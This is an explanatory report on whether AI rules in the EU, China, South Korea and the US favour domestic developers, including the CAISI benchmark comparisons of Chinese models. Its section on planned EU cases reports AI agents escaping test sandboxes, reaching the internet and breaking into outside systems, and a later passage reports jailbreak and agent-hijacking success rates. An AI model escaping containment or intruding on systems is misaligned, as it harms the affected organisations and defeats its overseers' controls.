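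Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. Most of the large American developers signed in the summer of 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and so did the European firms Mistral and Aleph Alpha. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, while Meta refused and said that the code went beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must show in some other way that it meets them. The Commission has to take a signatory's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine, and this advantage is open to foreign firms.

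European standards organisations write the standards for high-risk systems at the Commission's request, and a company that follows a finished standard is presumed to comply with the law. Foreign companies can send engineers through their European subsidiaries, but since a 2022 rule change, only national standards bodies can vote on standards the Commission has requested. The EU wanted to limit the influence of companies from outside Europe, which makes this the clearest example of deliberate design in the system. The change may not have harmed anyone, since standards written by Europeans can still be neutral. To show harm, a critic would need to point to a requirement that European products already meet and American ones don't. So far the main problem with the standards is that they are late.

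### The planned cases against Anthropic and OpenAI

Enforcement could show a bias against foreign firms that the law's text does not. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against the two companies in December 2026, though it may wait until January. Officially, the Commission had sent only requests for information and was still assessing the replies.

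Both cases concern AI agents, models that act on their own using software tools. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated cybersecurity test environment, reached the internet and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* describes how they exploited a previously unknown flaw in internal infrastructure software. Anthropic then reported three incidents of its own. Irregular, a company that ran tests for Anthropic, had misconfigured a simulated environment and given the model Claude real internet access. Claude broke into the systems of three organisations by fairly simple means, such as guessing weak passwords.

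The Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, whether they affected European companies, and how the two developers have since changed their risk assessments. It sent each developer two sets of questions and received the answers on 24 November.

These facts give the Commission a reason to investigate that has nothing to do with nationality. To see a bias, one would need a European developer whose agents had done something similar and whom the Commission had left alone. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, listed the developers involved in such incidents for the scientific panel on 9 October: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and some independent evaluators, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. There is no European developer on that list to compare. The Commission did choose two developers out of four,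 but all four belong to American companies, so the choice can't have been about origin. (It may have been about how serious the break-ins were.)

The legal basis is more open to attack. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release, and the escapes happened during tests. A Commission official told reporters that the Act doesn't apply during testing but does apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The companies may well challenge this broad reading in court. They could reasonably complain that the first developers to face it are American. The complaint would become serious if the Commission later took a narrower view when a European developer's model escaped.

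The way cases start could also create an imbalance that no official intended. Since July 2026, companies that build products on someone else's model have been able to complain about the model's provider through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). Most of the providers are American and many of the complainants will be European, so most complaints will be from European companies about American ones. However, a complaint is only a request for the Commission to look into a provider, and an American company that builds on a Mistral model may file one too.

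Mondaq's *AI Tools Under The Antitrust Spotlight* reports that the Commission opened investigations into Meta and Google in December 2025 under competition law, so these cases should be counted separately from those under the AI Act. Meta had barred businesses that mainly offer an AI assistant from a version of WhatsApp for companies, while keeping its own assistant on WhatsApp. If the Commission wins the Meta case, OpenAI stands to gain along with any European rival.

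### What the 2026 amendments changed

The first major amendments to the Act came into force on 27 July 2026. They postponed the duties for high-risk systems in fields such as hiring, credit and policing from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices and toys to 2 August 2028. The amendments did not delay the duties for general-purpose models, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponements to late standards and delays in setting up the national authorities.

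The suspicion that this timing favours European suppliers conflicts with Nagrath's claim that the high-risk systems in Europe are largely American-built. If Nagrath is right, American companies got most of the relief.

The relief for smaller companies more plausibly favours Europe. The amendments extend simpler documentation and lower exposure to fines, previously reserved for small and medium-sized enterprises, to companies with fewer than 750 employees and either turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million (Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026)). The recitals give the growth of companies in the EU as the reason. An American start-up of that size can claim the same relief, but the large American providers can't, and most European AI companies are small. The relief can be justified without regard to origin, since a fixed cost takes a much larger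 share of a small company's revenue, but small companies can also make dangerous systems, which weakens that case.

The amendments also moved more supervision to Brussels. The Commission's AI Office now has sole authority over most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and over those built into the largest online platforms and search engines. ChatGPT, Gemini and Mistral's chatbot, Le Chat, therefore have the same supervisor. The office can inspect premises, accept binding commitments and charge up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a violation continues. This will affect foreign companies most, but they also gain from dealing with one authority instead of 27 national ones, some of which might have been keener to help a local rival.

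Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says that Brussels only gained time. Raposo objects that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, an objection that would apply equally to German and American providers.

### Late releases in Europe

The best-documented delays in bringing American AI products to Europe come from laws other than the AI Act. Critics of EU rules often point out that these products arrive late or not at all, which would hurt Europeans as well as the companies.

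Google released its Bard chatbot in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but in the EU only that July, after the Irish data protection regulator complained that it had received too little information about privacy. Meta postponed its AI assistant in Europe in June 2024, when the same regulator asked it not to train on Europeans' public posts, and launched it in March 2025. Apple kept its AI features off European iPhones until April 2025 and blamed the Digital Markets Act. These delays came before the AI Act's duties for model providers began, so those duties could have caused them only if the companies held back in advance, and the companies gave other reasons. Privacy law also binds Mistral, but the Digital Markets Act does not because Mistral is not a gatekeeper.

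Delays after August 2026 would be better evidence about the AI Act, since the Commission can now fine model providers. Researchers could compare how long each developer, European or foreign, takes to bring a new model to EU users after its first release elsewhere. If American developers began to wait and Mistral didn't, the Act would be a plausible cause, though large companies might also be more cautious because they have more turnover at stake.

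France gives some indication of how much a European company gains when an American rival restricts its products. Google has limited its AI search features there, probably because of its long dispute with French publishers over payment for news. SE Ranking finds that Mistral sends 0.85% of AI-referred website visits in France, about 3.5 times its share in the EU as a whole. It attributes this partly to the limits on Google's AI and partly to Mistral's partnership with the news agency AFP, which improves its answers in French. Even so, Mistral's share there fell from 0.90% the year before, and Claude overtook it.

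## What approval, registration and threshold rules do to foreign developers

The EU's AI Act requires no licence, but China makes providers of public chatbots wait for approval. South Korea and several American states rely mainly on numerical thresholds, though South Korea also requires security certificates from companies that sell to its government.

### China's review, step by step

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Companies that only research a model or use it internally are exempt. A French carmaker could therefore run Mistral's weights for its engineers in Shanghai without a review, but would need one to put the same model in cars it sells there.

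China requires providers of a public service that can shape opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithm with the authorities. The rules don't define either capacity. Officials call the procedure a filing, but *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes it as a formal review before release, which in effect makes it a licensing rule.

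The details of the assessment come from National Technical Committee 260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (2024). The committee writes China's cybersecurity standards. An applicant goes through roughly these steps:

1. It checks its training data. It may not use a source if more than 5% of the material is illegal or "unhealthy", or any information that China's cybersecurity laws and policies block.
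2. It builds a list of at least 10,000 keywords for filtering. It also writes at least 2,000 questions to test the model's output, 500 that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer.
3. It tests the model itself or hires an outside agency, and reports whether the model meets each requirement.
4. It submits the report to the local office of the internet regulator. If that office recommends the model, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) reviews it with other national authorities.
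5. The CAC adds the service to a public register.

A company that builds an app on a registered model has a lighter duty and registers only with the local authorities.

Much of this assessment is a fixed test with numerical pass marks. For example, at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. The measures also require providers to explain their data sources, labelling rules and algorithms, and require officials to keep trade secrets confidential. The measures don't mention model weights, which the EU can demand, but they do require providers to give any "necessary" technical and data support.

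China's safety test covers content far more than dangerous capabilities. National Technical Committee 260 tells providers to watch closely for models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help someone make biological weapons, but the required questions don't cover those risks. A national standard based on this document took effect in November 2025. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a translation by a Georgetown University research centre, notes that competition among Chinese developers makes it unclear how far officials can enforce the stricter parts.

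### Whose models are on the register

By the end of October 2026, China had registered 1,245 generative AI services and 955 apps built on them, according to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026). The number of registered services had risen by 133 in two months. Neither total is a count of models or companies, since one company can register several services.

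At least three foreign companies are on China's register. Mercedes-Benz's in-car assistant passed the state filing in November 2025, the first model from a foreign-invested company in Beijing to do so, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025). Apple and Samsung followed in July 2026, when the CAC announced that it had registered seven AI services for phones. The other five came from Chinese brands such as Huawei and Xiaomi (天极网's *苹果华为三星等品牌7款手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案*).

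Mercedes, Apple and Samsung rely heavily on Chinese models. Mercedes uses Skylark, a model from the Chinese video company Douyin. Apple Intelligence draws on models from Alibaba and Baidu, a source told Reuters (*Apple Intelligence AI service cleared for use on iPhones in China*, 2026). Samsung will put a small model from the Beijing start-up ModelBest on several of its phones, according to the July 2026 newsletter of the Beijing law firm Merits & Tree.

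Apple has also trained its own model for China, with Alibaba's support. This would make it the first foreign company with Beijing's approval to offer a proprietary model there, according to *Apple trains its own AI model for China market with Alibaba’s support*, an August 2026 Reuters report in The Indian Express. So until Apple's approval, the register held foreign brands but apparently no foreign company's own model. It was unclear which tasks would use Apple's model and which would use the Chinese ones.

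### Why foreign models are missing

Part of the explanation is that the measures require services to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and not to harm the nation's image. Chinese developers must meet the same requirements, but they build for the Chinese market from the start, while a foreign developer would have to produce a separate version.

The rule on training data makes this much harder than adding a filter. China blocks Wikipedia, so a developer that trained a model on Wikipedia would break the rule as written and could comply only by training another model. The committee's draft banned material blocked under cybersecurity laws. The final text added cybersecurity policies, a vaguer category, as Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* points out. Chinese developers probably use some of the same foreign pages, and it is hard to know how strictly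 officials check, but the rule may help explain why Apple trained a separate model.

The measures also leave room for official discretion, because they set no deadline for the security assessment and no grounds for refusal. In 2024 a senior CAC official told the Financial Times that foreign device makers would face a "difficult and long process" with their own models, but a "simple and straightforward" one if they used Chinese models that already had approval (MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Faces Complex Approval Process in China* (2024)). The official may only have meant that the CAC doesn't need to test an approved model again. Even so, the remark is direct evidence that a neutral rule steers foreign companies towards Chinese suppliers.

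The committee's 2024 document went further, requiring anyone who builds a public service on another company's foundation model to choose one that the provider has already filed. A Chinese start-up can download Mistral's weights, but it can't offer the public a chatbot based on them unless the model is on file.

Apple's wait for registration is hard to interpret as evidence of delay. Alibaba confirmed its partnership with Apple in February 2025, and the CAC registered the service 17 months later. The average filing in Beijing takes two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026), after the city introduced one-on-one guidance for applicants. The two figures aren't comparable, because Apple spent some of the 17 months adapting its features to Chinese rules and may have applied late. Apple also mistakenly let its AI features go live in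 China briefly without approval, according to The Next Web's *Apple Intelligence briefly goes live in China without approval*.

The leading American developers have also chosen to stay out of China. OpenAI doesn't list mainland China among the places it serves, and in July 2024 it began blocking access to its models from there. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China either, and in September 2025 it extended its ban to companies anywhere that are more than half Chinese-owned. China blocks ChatGPT's website. If either side lifted its restriction, the other's would still keep the chatbot out, so the absence of ChatGPT and Claude is weak evidence of how the registration system affects foreign developers.

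Companies that want to sell in China are a better test. Samsung develops its own models and sells phones in China, so a refusal to serve the market can't explain why it turned to ModelBest. It may have found the Chinese model better or cheaper. But Apple and Mercedes also turned to local suppliers, as one would expect if the official's description of the process was accurate.

Officials do enforce the rules against Chinese companies. Merits & Tree reports that in a campaign that began in April 2026, regulators took action against more than 14,000 AI products for failures that included not filing. In December the cybersecurity bureau of China's police said that more than 60% of the companies it had inspected had problems with their training data, even though the inspected models and services had already completed filing or registration. It called filing an entry procedure rather than proof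 of safety, according to 联合早报's *中国公安部网安局：逾六成受检企业AI训练数据存在合规问题*. These findings would weaken China's position if another government challenged the system, because China would have to show how much the review contributes to its aims.

### South Korea's fixed numbers

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, doesn't require developers to wait for approval. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and report the results to the science ministry. None of the 33 models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list was Korean, and only two American models were known to exceed 10²⁶, so in practice the duty initially fell on foreign developers. But a ministry that wanted to burden foreign developers would have chosen a lower threshold, such as 10²⁵, which could have covered most of the list without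 affecting a Korean company.

The thresholds exempt small foreign companies from appointing a local representative. OpenAI and Google almost certainly need one, since millions of Koreans use their chatbots. A developer such as Cohere, which sells mainly to businesses, could stay below all three thresholds, two for revenue and one for users. A free chatbot can reach the threshold of a million daily users while earning almost nothing.

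The penalties are also small. The maximum fine under the Act is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. If a representative cost $300,000 a year, as in the earlier invented example, a company that cared only about money would pay the fine instead of appointing one. Microsoft's largest possible fine as a model provider under the EU's AI Act is $8.5 billion, more than 400,000 times as much. A foreign company therefore has far more reason to fear the EU's fines, even though they don't depend on a company's origin and the Korean rule explicitly does.

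### Cloud certificates and chip tenders

The American complaints about South Korea listed by The Asia Business Daily concern government purchasing and data rather than the AI Basic Act. Korean agencies may buy cloud services only from companies with a security certificate. Under the traditional rules, an agency's data had to be stored on machines physically separate from those of commercial customers. This suits a Korean company with a local data centre but is expensive for Amazon or Google, which keep costs down by sharing equipment among customers around the world.

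South Korea later split the certificate into three grades and relaxed the physical separation rule for the lowest. Microsoft, Google and Amazon obtained that grade between December 2024 and spring 2025. A newer framework from the country's intelligence service sorts government data into three levels of sensitivity, and American cloud companies worry that it will still require separation for most data.

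The encryption rule is harder to defend. Public bodies must buy network equipment with certified encryption, and the intelligence service certifies the Korean algorithms ARIA and SEED but not AES, the standard most of the world uses. According to the US trade representative, the Korean algorithms meet international standards but only South Korea uses them, so American manufacturers have to build a separate product for one country. This is the kind of cost at issue in Sykes's definition of protectionism. To justify the rule, South Korea would need to explain what protection ARIA offers that AES doesn't.

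Kim (2026), in *The United States Sets Its Sights on Korea’s AI Infrastructure*, an opinion column in a Korean financial newspaper, calls network separation and the cloud certificate minimum safeguards for public data. Kim also cites the TikTok law as evidence that the United States restricts foreign apps on security grounds too. That is a fair point about consistency, but it does little to justify the encryption requirements, since the foreign product is at least as widely trusted.

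These arguments don't apply to the Korean-only tender of May 2025, in which no American supplier could have qualified by being safer. South Korea and the United States have both joined the WTO's separate agreement on government purchasing, which requires equal treatment in the tenders it covers. The outcome of a legal challenge would depend on whether the agreement covered this tender and whether South Korea could justify the restriction on security grounds.

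South Korea also requires a permit to export location data, and as of 31 December 2025 it had never granted one, according to the American report. The report's objections include permit conditions such as building a data centre in the country. American companies can't plan around this requirement as they can around the AI Basic Act's numerical thresholds.

### American size thresholds

American states have written rules that apply mostly to American companies. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, put their heaviest duties on developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Federal proposals use similar thresholds.

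| Rule | Size condition | Main duties above it |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Over $500 million in revenue, including affiliates | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Over $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| FRONTIER Act (House bill) | Tiers by size of developer | Publish a safety framework; the very largest must also hire licensed verifiers |
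| Anthropic's framework | Over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | Test models, publish safety plans, accept outside evaluation |

These thresholds do exempt smaller foreign developers. The clearest example is Mistral, whose two models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list are above the EU's threshold but only about a tenth and a fifth of the way to California's. Mistral was therefore subject to the EU's strictest duties but exempt from California's rules. A San Francisco start-up with a model of the same size gets the same exemption.

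California requires developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish basic information about each new model and report serious incidents, even if their revenue is below the threshold. This is a sensible use of a revenue threshold because it lowers costs for small companies without exempting them from incident reporting.

The revenue threshold counts worldwide revenue, which can put a foreign company at a disadvantage. Suppose a foreign developer earns $40 million of its $600 million revenue in the United States. If it keeps 25% of its American revenue before compliance costs, and the rules cost it $20 million a year, it loses $10 million a year by staying in the American market. An American company with the same margin and compliance costs that earned all $600 million at home would make $130 million. Counting only American revenue would remove the problem. The problem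 is probably small in practice, since a developer can publish the same safety framework in every state and country for far less than $20 million.

The thresholds in Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework, as described by Baker Botts, count only revenue from AI. Alibaba's shopping business counts towards the $500 million threshold in California's rule but wouldn't count towards Anthropic's, though Alibaba might cross the line on AI revenue alone. Anthropic's alternative test, $1 billion in yearly research spending, would cover a rich laboratory with few customers. It is looser for developers in countries with lower salaries, where the same money pays for more research.

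Regulators would also find it harder to check foreign developers' revenue and computing power use. A listed American company publishes audited accounts, while a private Chinese laboratory may publish neither figure. The rule's wording treats both alike, but a California official can more easily prove that Google exceeds the threshold than that a company in Hangzhou does.

Exempting smaller foreign developers leaves a gap in safety. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 nearly matched the best American models and is the world's largest open model, with 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Merits & Tree. If Moonshot's revenue were below $500 million, California would not require it to publish a safety framework, but an American company with an equally capable model and enough customers to exceed that threshold would have to publish one. American developers can complain about this to their legislators but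 not to the WTO, because its national treatment rules protect foreign companies from discrimination by a government, not the government's own companies.

### Who decides in the federal bills

No federal bill on frontier models had become law by early December 2026. The main proposals have similar thresholds but differ more in how much discretion they give officials.

According to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), the FRONTIER Act would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold the Commerce Department could change by rule. The bill's official title refers to "interstate and foreign commerce", so its sponsors evidently had cross-border sales in mind. Its tiers depend on the developer's size, and a large foreign developer would owe the same duties as a large American one.

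The Commerce Department's licensing rules for independent verifiers could matter more to foreign companies than the thresholds. Suppose Alibaba or Mistral grew into the top tier and already had an auditor at home. If the department licensed only American organisations, the developer would have to pay for a second audit and show confidential material to a company it hadn't chosen freely. A British evaluator experienced in testing frontier models would lose the business too. Requiring technical competence and independence instead would keep out bad auditors without excluding qualified foreign ones.

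Under Anthropic's draft bill, evaluators would register rather than obtain a licence. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that developers could pay evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Neither CNA nor Baker Botts mentions a nationality condition for developers or evaluators. The Commerce Department could suspend a model only on listed grounds and with a judge's order, and the draft would explicitly bar every other federal agency from suspending one.

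Anthropic has its own reasons for wanting this. In June 2026 Washington forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA. Official discretion hurt Anthropic even though it is an American company with lawyers and lobbyists in the capital, so a foreign developer without them would have even more use for a list of grounds and review by a judge. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Some of what makes it weaker would protect foreign developers.

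In September, senators were drafting another version that would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe and let companies challenge those decisions in federal court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The senators had not published a text and were still discussing how much power the government should have.

Anthropic's draft requires the government to win in court before a model is taken off the market, while the Senate version requires the company to win before it can release the model. If a case took eight months and a model's potential sales halved every four months, a developer that won would still have lost three-quarters of the model's potential revenue. The Senate rule would formally treat American and foreign developers alike, but officials might be more willing to block a company with few American employees and no senator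 to intervene on its behalf than to block Google.

### The White House accord

The administration has so far relied mainly on voluntary agreements. On 29 September 2026 several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. On 3 December the White House said that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The six, all American, are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX.

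A foreign developer avoids the cost of these promises for now, as it does under the state thresholds, but may face costs later. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. If Congress or the Commerce Department copies them into binding rules, the six companies will already comply and may have helped shape the standards, while Mistral or Cohere would have to adapt. The EU, by contrast, let American developers take part when it drafted its own voluntary code.

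## Whether government examiners favour home firms

Even a fair rule can become a trade barrier if officials apply it more strictly to foreign firms. This bias is hard to check for in AI testing, because few governments test models and fewer publish the results. But patent offices and food inspectors have made similar decisions for decades, and economists have studied their records.

### Patents and their twins

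Until 1836, foreigners could get an American patent only if they had lived in the country for two years and declared that they intended to become citizens. The WTO's intellectual property agreement now requires members to treat foreigners no less favourably than their own nationals in patent matters. According to Petit, van Pottelsberghe and Gimeno-Fabra (2021), this agreement and other patent treaties stop governments from using examination as trade protection.

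Comparing grant rates doesn't show whether patent examiners favour local applicants, since foreigners may file better or worse inventions than locals. But inventors often apply for a patent on the same invention in several countries. If examiners treat these "twin" applications differently, the quality of the invention can't be the reason.

*Patent examination outcomes and the national treatment principle* (Webster, Jensen and Palangkaraya, 2014) compared 47,947 matched applications at the European and Japanese patent offices. Domestic inventors were more likely to get a patent, and their advantage was larger in technologies in which the home economy specialised. The applications dated from the early 1990s. All had succeeded in the United States, so the result may not hold for weaker inventions. *Are Foreigners Treated Equally under the Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights*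 (de Rassenfosse, Jensen and colleagues, 2019) examined the five largest patent offices and found a systematic bias against foreign firms. Foreign firms could avoid some of it by filing through the Patent Cooperation Treaty, which allows one international application before the national ones.

A study of China comes closest to the situation in AI, because it separates technologies that the government considers strategic from the rest. de Rassenfosse and Raiteri (2020), in *Technology protectionism and the patent system*, examined 477,854 applications filed in China between 2001 and 2009. They took their list of strategic technologies from a 2006 government plan and matched it to 97 of 6,812 patent classes. For each invention they calculated *c*, the share of its twins that seven other patent offices had granted, as a measure of how much it deserved a patent. Their model was roughly

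chance of a grant = c + β₁F + β₂S + β₃(F × S) + other factors,

where F is 1 for a foreign applicant and S is 1 for a strategic technology. The other factors included the record of the applicant's law firm. β₁ measures a general bias against foreigners, and β₃ measures any extra bias in strategic fields.

The general bias was small, between 1.3 and 3 percentage points after all controls, and de Rassenfosse and Raiteri call it negligible. In strategic fields, foreigners' chance of getting a patent was a further four to seven points lower. This gap was two to three points for applications filed before 2006 and almost eight for later ones. It was largest in biotechnology, energy, and information and communications technology, and not statistically significant in the other strategic fields, where samples were small. Foreigners who got a strategic patent were also more likely to receive a narrower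 one than they had asked for.

The study's headline figure is that foreigners were 50% more likely to be refused a strategic patent. Chinese applicants in the sample failed 26.4% of the time, and adding four to seven percentage points would raise that rate by only 15% to 27%. The 50% must therefore be measured against a lower refusal rate or include the general bias.

Comparing twin applications could mislead, because the American office, for example, may have been too generous to American inventors. To test this, de Rassenfosse and Raiteri randomly changed some of the patents that foreign firms had been granted at home into refusals and ran the analysis again. The gap for strategic applications remained even when they changed a quarter of them. They couldn't observe how the Chinese office made its decisions, so they don't claim that anyone discriminated on purpose. The office might, for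 instance, have given foreign strategic applications to its most experienced and strictest examiners, which would still be unequal treatment.

The finding of little general bias is less secure. One version of the analysis suggested that Chinese examiners favoured foreigners. When the researchers kept only inventions that applicants had also filed at the American, European and Japanese offices, they instead found a home advantage of 7.4 points. Only 4% of the applications came from Chinese firms, since most Chinese firms file only at home and so have no matching foreign applications.

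### Food and drugs at the American border

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must prove that a domestic product breaks the rules before keeping it off the market, but it can refuse an import that "appears to violate" them. Inspectors examine about 1% of the imports the FDA regulates, mostly by looking at and smelling the goods at the port, and send some samples to a laboratory.

*Hidden Protectionism?* (Grundke and Moser 2016; journal version 2019) related US imports of 93 groups of products, including food, drugs and medical devices, to the FDA's refusals from 2002 to 2014. Inspectors check fast-growing imports more often, which can make refusals look harmless to trade. Grundke and Moser corrected for this using past refusals of the same product from the same country.

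Refusals had no significant effect on exports to the United States from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. For the average non-OECD country, a one-standard-deviation increase in refusals cut exports to the United States by about $2.8 billion in the short run and close to $5 billion in the long run. The loss came from refusals made without a laboratory test and was greatest between 2008 and 2012, when American unemployment was high. Refusals of goods from these countries also rose by 4% to 6% in those years, even after allowing for new American product rules. Other research had found no fall in the quality of American imports during the crisis.

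Grundke and Moser conclude that the results are consistent with hidden protectionism but don't prove it. The FDA's budget and staff grew in the same period, and it may have sent the extra inspectors to check the riskiest products. The study also doesn't compare foreign producers with American ones. It shows that discretion hurt some foreign producers more than others, so it bears on most-favoured-nation treatment as much as on whether examiners favour home firms.

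### When tariffs fall

Bias can also enter when officials write the rules. If governments tighten technical rules after cutting tariffs, the rules may be replacing the lost protection. In *Trade Policy Substitution*, Beverelli, Boffa and Keck (2014) tested whether a country was more likely to face a complaint about a product in the year after it cut the tariff on that product. They used the complaints, known as trade concerns, that WTO members raised about each other's new measures between 1996 and 2011.

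After a tariff cut, OECD members were 0.7% to 1.4% more likely to face a complaint about their technical rules, while other countries were 2.3% to 3.7% less likely. Complaints about food safety and animal and plant health rules became more likely in both groups. The estimates refer to tariff cuts of very different sizes, so their direction is more reliable than their magnitude.

Beverelli and colleagues cite an earlier study of Colombia's trade reforms, which found that tariffs and other barriers fell together, rather than other barriers replacing tariffs. Where rules did tighten, it may have been because consumers wanted more protection once more foreign products were on sale. Beverelli and colleagues say they can't distinguish this from protectionism.

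AI models face no tariffs, so a testing rule has none to replace. Part of the economic reasoning about standards and tariffs still applies, namely that governments tighten a standard when domestic firms can meet it more cheaply than foreign ones. This would make American licensing rules more suspect than Belgian or Brazilian ones, because American developers are the ones with large compliance departments.

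### American tests of Chinese models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has published the most detailed government comparisons of domestic and foreign models. These reports are not licensing decisions, so they show how a government tests foreign models but not how it would license them.

| Published | Chinese models | Main finding |
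|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Behind American models in performance, cost and security |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Best Chinese model at its release, but behind in hacking and software tasks |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind, but cheap for its ability |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Level with an American model six months older; mixed results on security |
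| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (tested with the UK) | Far below the best American models at hacking |

The first report, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, compared the three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. It reports that the best American model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When testers used a common trick for getting past safeguards, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. AI agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions designed to divert them from their users' tasks.

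The report's presentation was much more partisan than its numbers. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, introduced it as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". But CAISI had tested only one Chinese company's models, so its results are no evidence about Mistral's or Cohere's models. CAISI is also the American AI industry's main point of contact in the government, and President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models in particular.

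Critics also objected to the framing. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Eric Hartford points out that the report contains no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or data theft. That is a fair reply to anyone who cites the report as proof of sabotage, but it doesn't rebut the findings about weak safeguards, which matter to users whether or not the developer intended them.

In one test, CAISI measured how often models repeated misleading claims by the Chinese Communist Party. DeepSeek's models did so four times as often as the American ones. The result is useful to buyers, but a test of propaganda from only one country will nearly always favour models from other countries.

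### Which American model to compare with

CAISI gave Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking eight tests of hacking, programming, science and mathematics. Kimi beat GPT-5 on one test and Opus 4 on three, but it beat gpt-oss on seven. GPT-5 and Opus 4 are closed models, while gpt-oss, like Kimi, has published weights. Kimi therefore looks well behind the best American models but ahead of the American model most like it. CAISI published all the scores, so readers can make either comparison.

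The choice of tests also affects the result. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about level with American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) put it eight months behind, using nine benchmarks, two of which were not public. On a public science test, V4 Pro scored 90%, against 96% for GPT-5.5. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another language, it scored 44%, against 78% for GPT-5.5.

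A developer can't easily check an examiner's secret test, and might suspect that it favours home products. But secrecy prevents models from seeing the questions in training. V4 Pro also scored lower than GPT-5.5, 46% against 79%, on a partly secret reasoning test from an outside foundation. This makes it less likely that V4 Pro's lower score on CAISI's own test was caused by the test itself.

CAISI took some precautions that a biased examiner would probably skip. It fixed the list of benchmarks in advance, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. It also reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American model, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven tests. It chose GPT-5.4 mini by excluding American models that performed much worse or cost much more per unit of text, so it compared V4 Pro with its toughest American competitor.

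The set-up still differed between countries. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers used the American models through online services but downloaded the Chinese models' weights and ran them on CAISI's servers. CAISI warns that the developers' own services might give different results, especially on safeguards. In the safeguard tests, the American models had their developers' extra filters switched on, while the downloaded models had only the caution learned in training. This is realistic for customers who run the weights themselves, but the tests mix the effect of open release with that of nationality.

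In its ability tests, CAISI did the reverse and used American models with the extra filters switched off. This probably raised their scores, making them look better as products and more dangerous as hacking tools. Whether this counts as a bias towards home firms depends on what the government does with the results.

The private biology test in the same report has another weakness. It measures whether a model answers sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers are correct. A weak model that confidently makes things up would therefore score as more dangerous than it is. GLM-5.2 answered such questions more often than the American models. The report also included a result in GLM-5.2's favour, as none of the publicly known hijacking attacks that CAISI tried on it succeeded.

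### Tests by two governments

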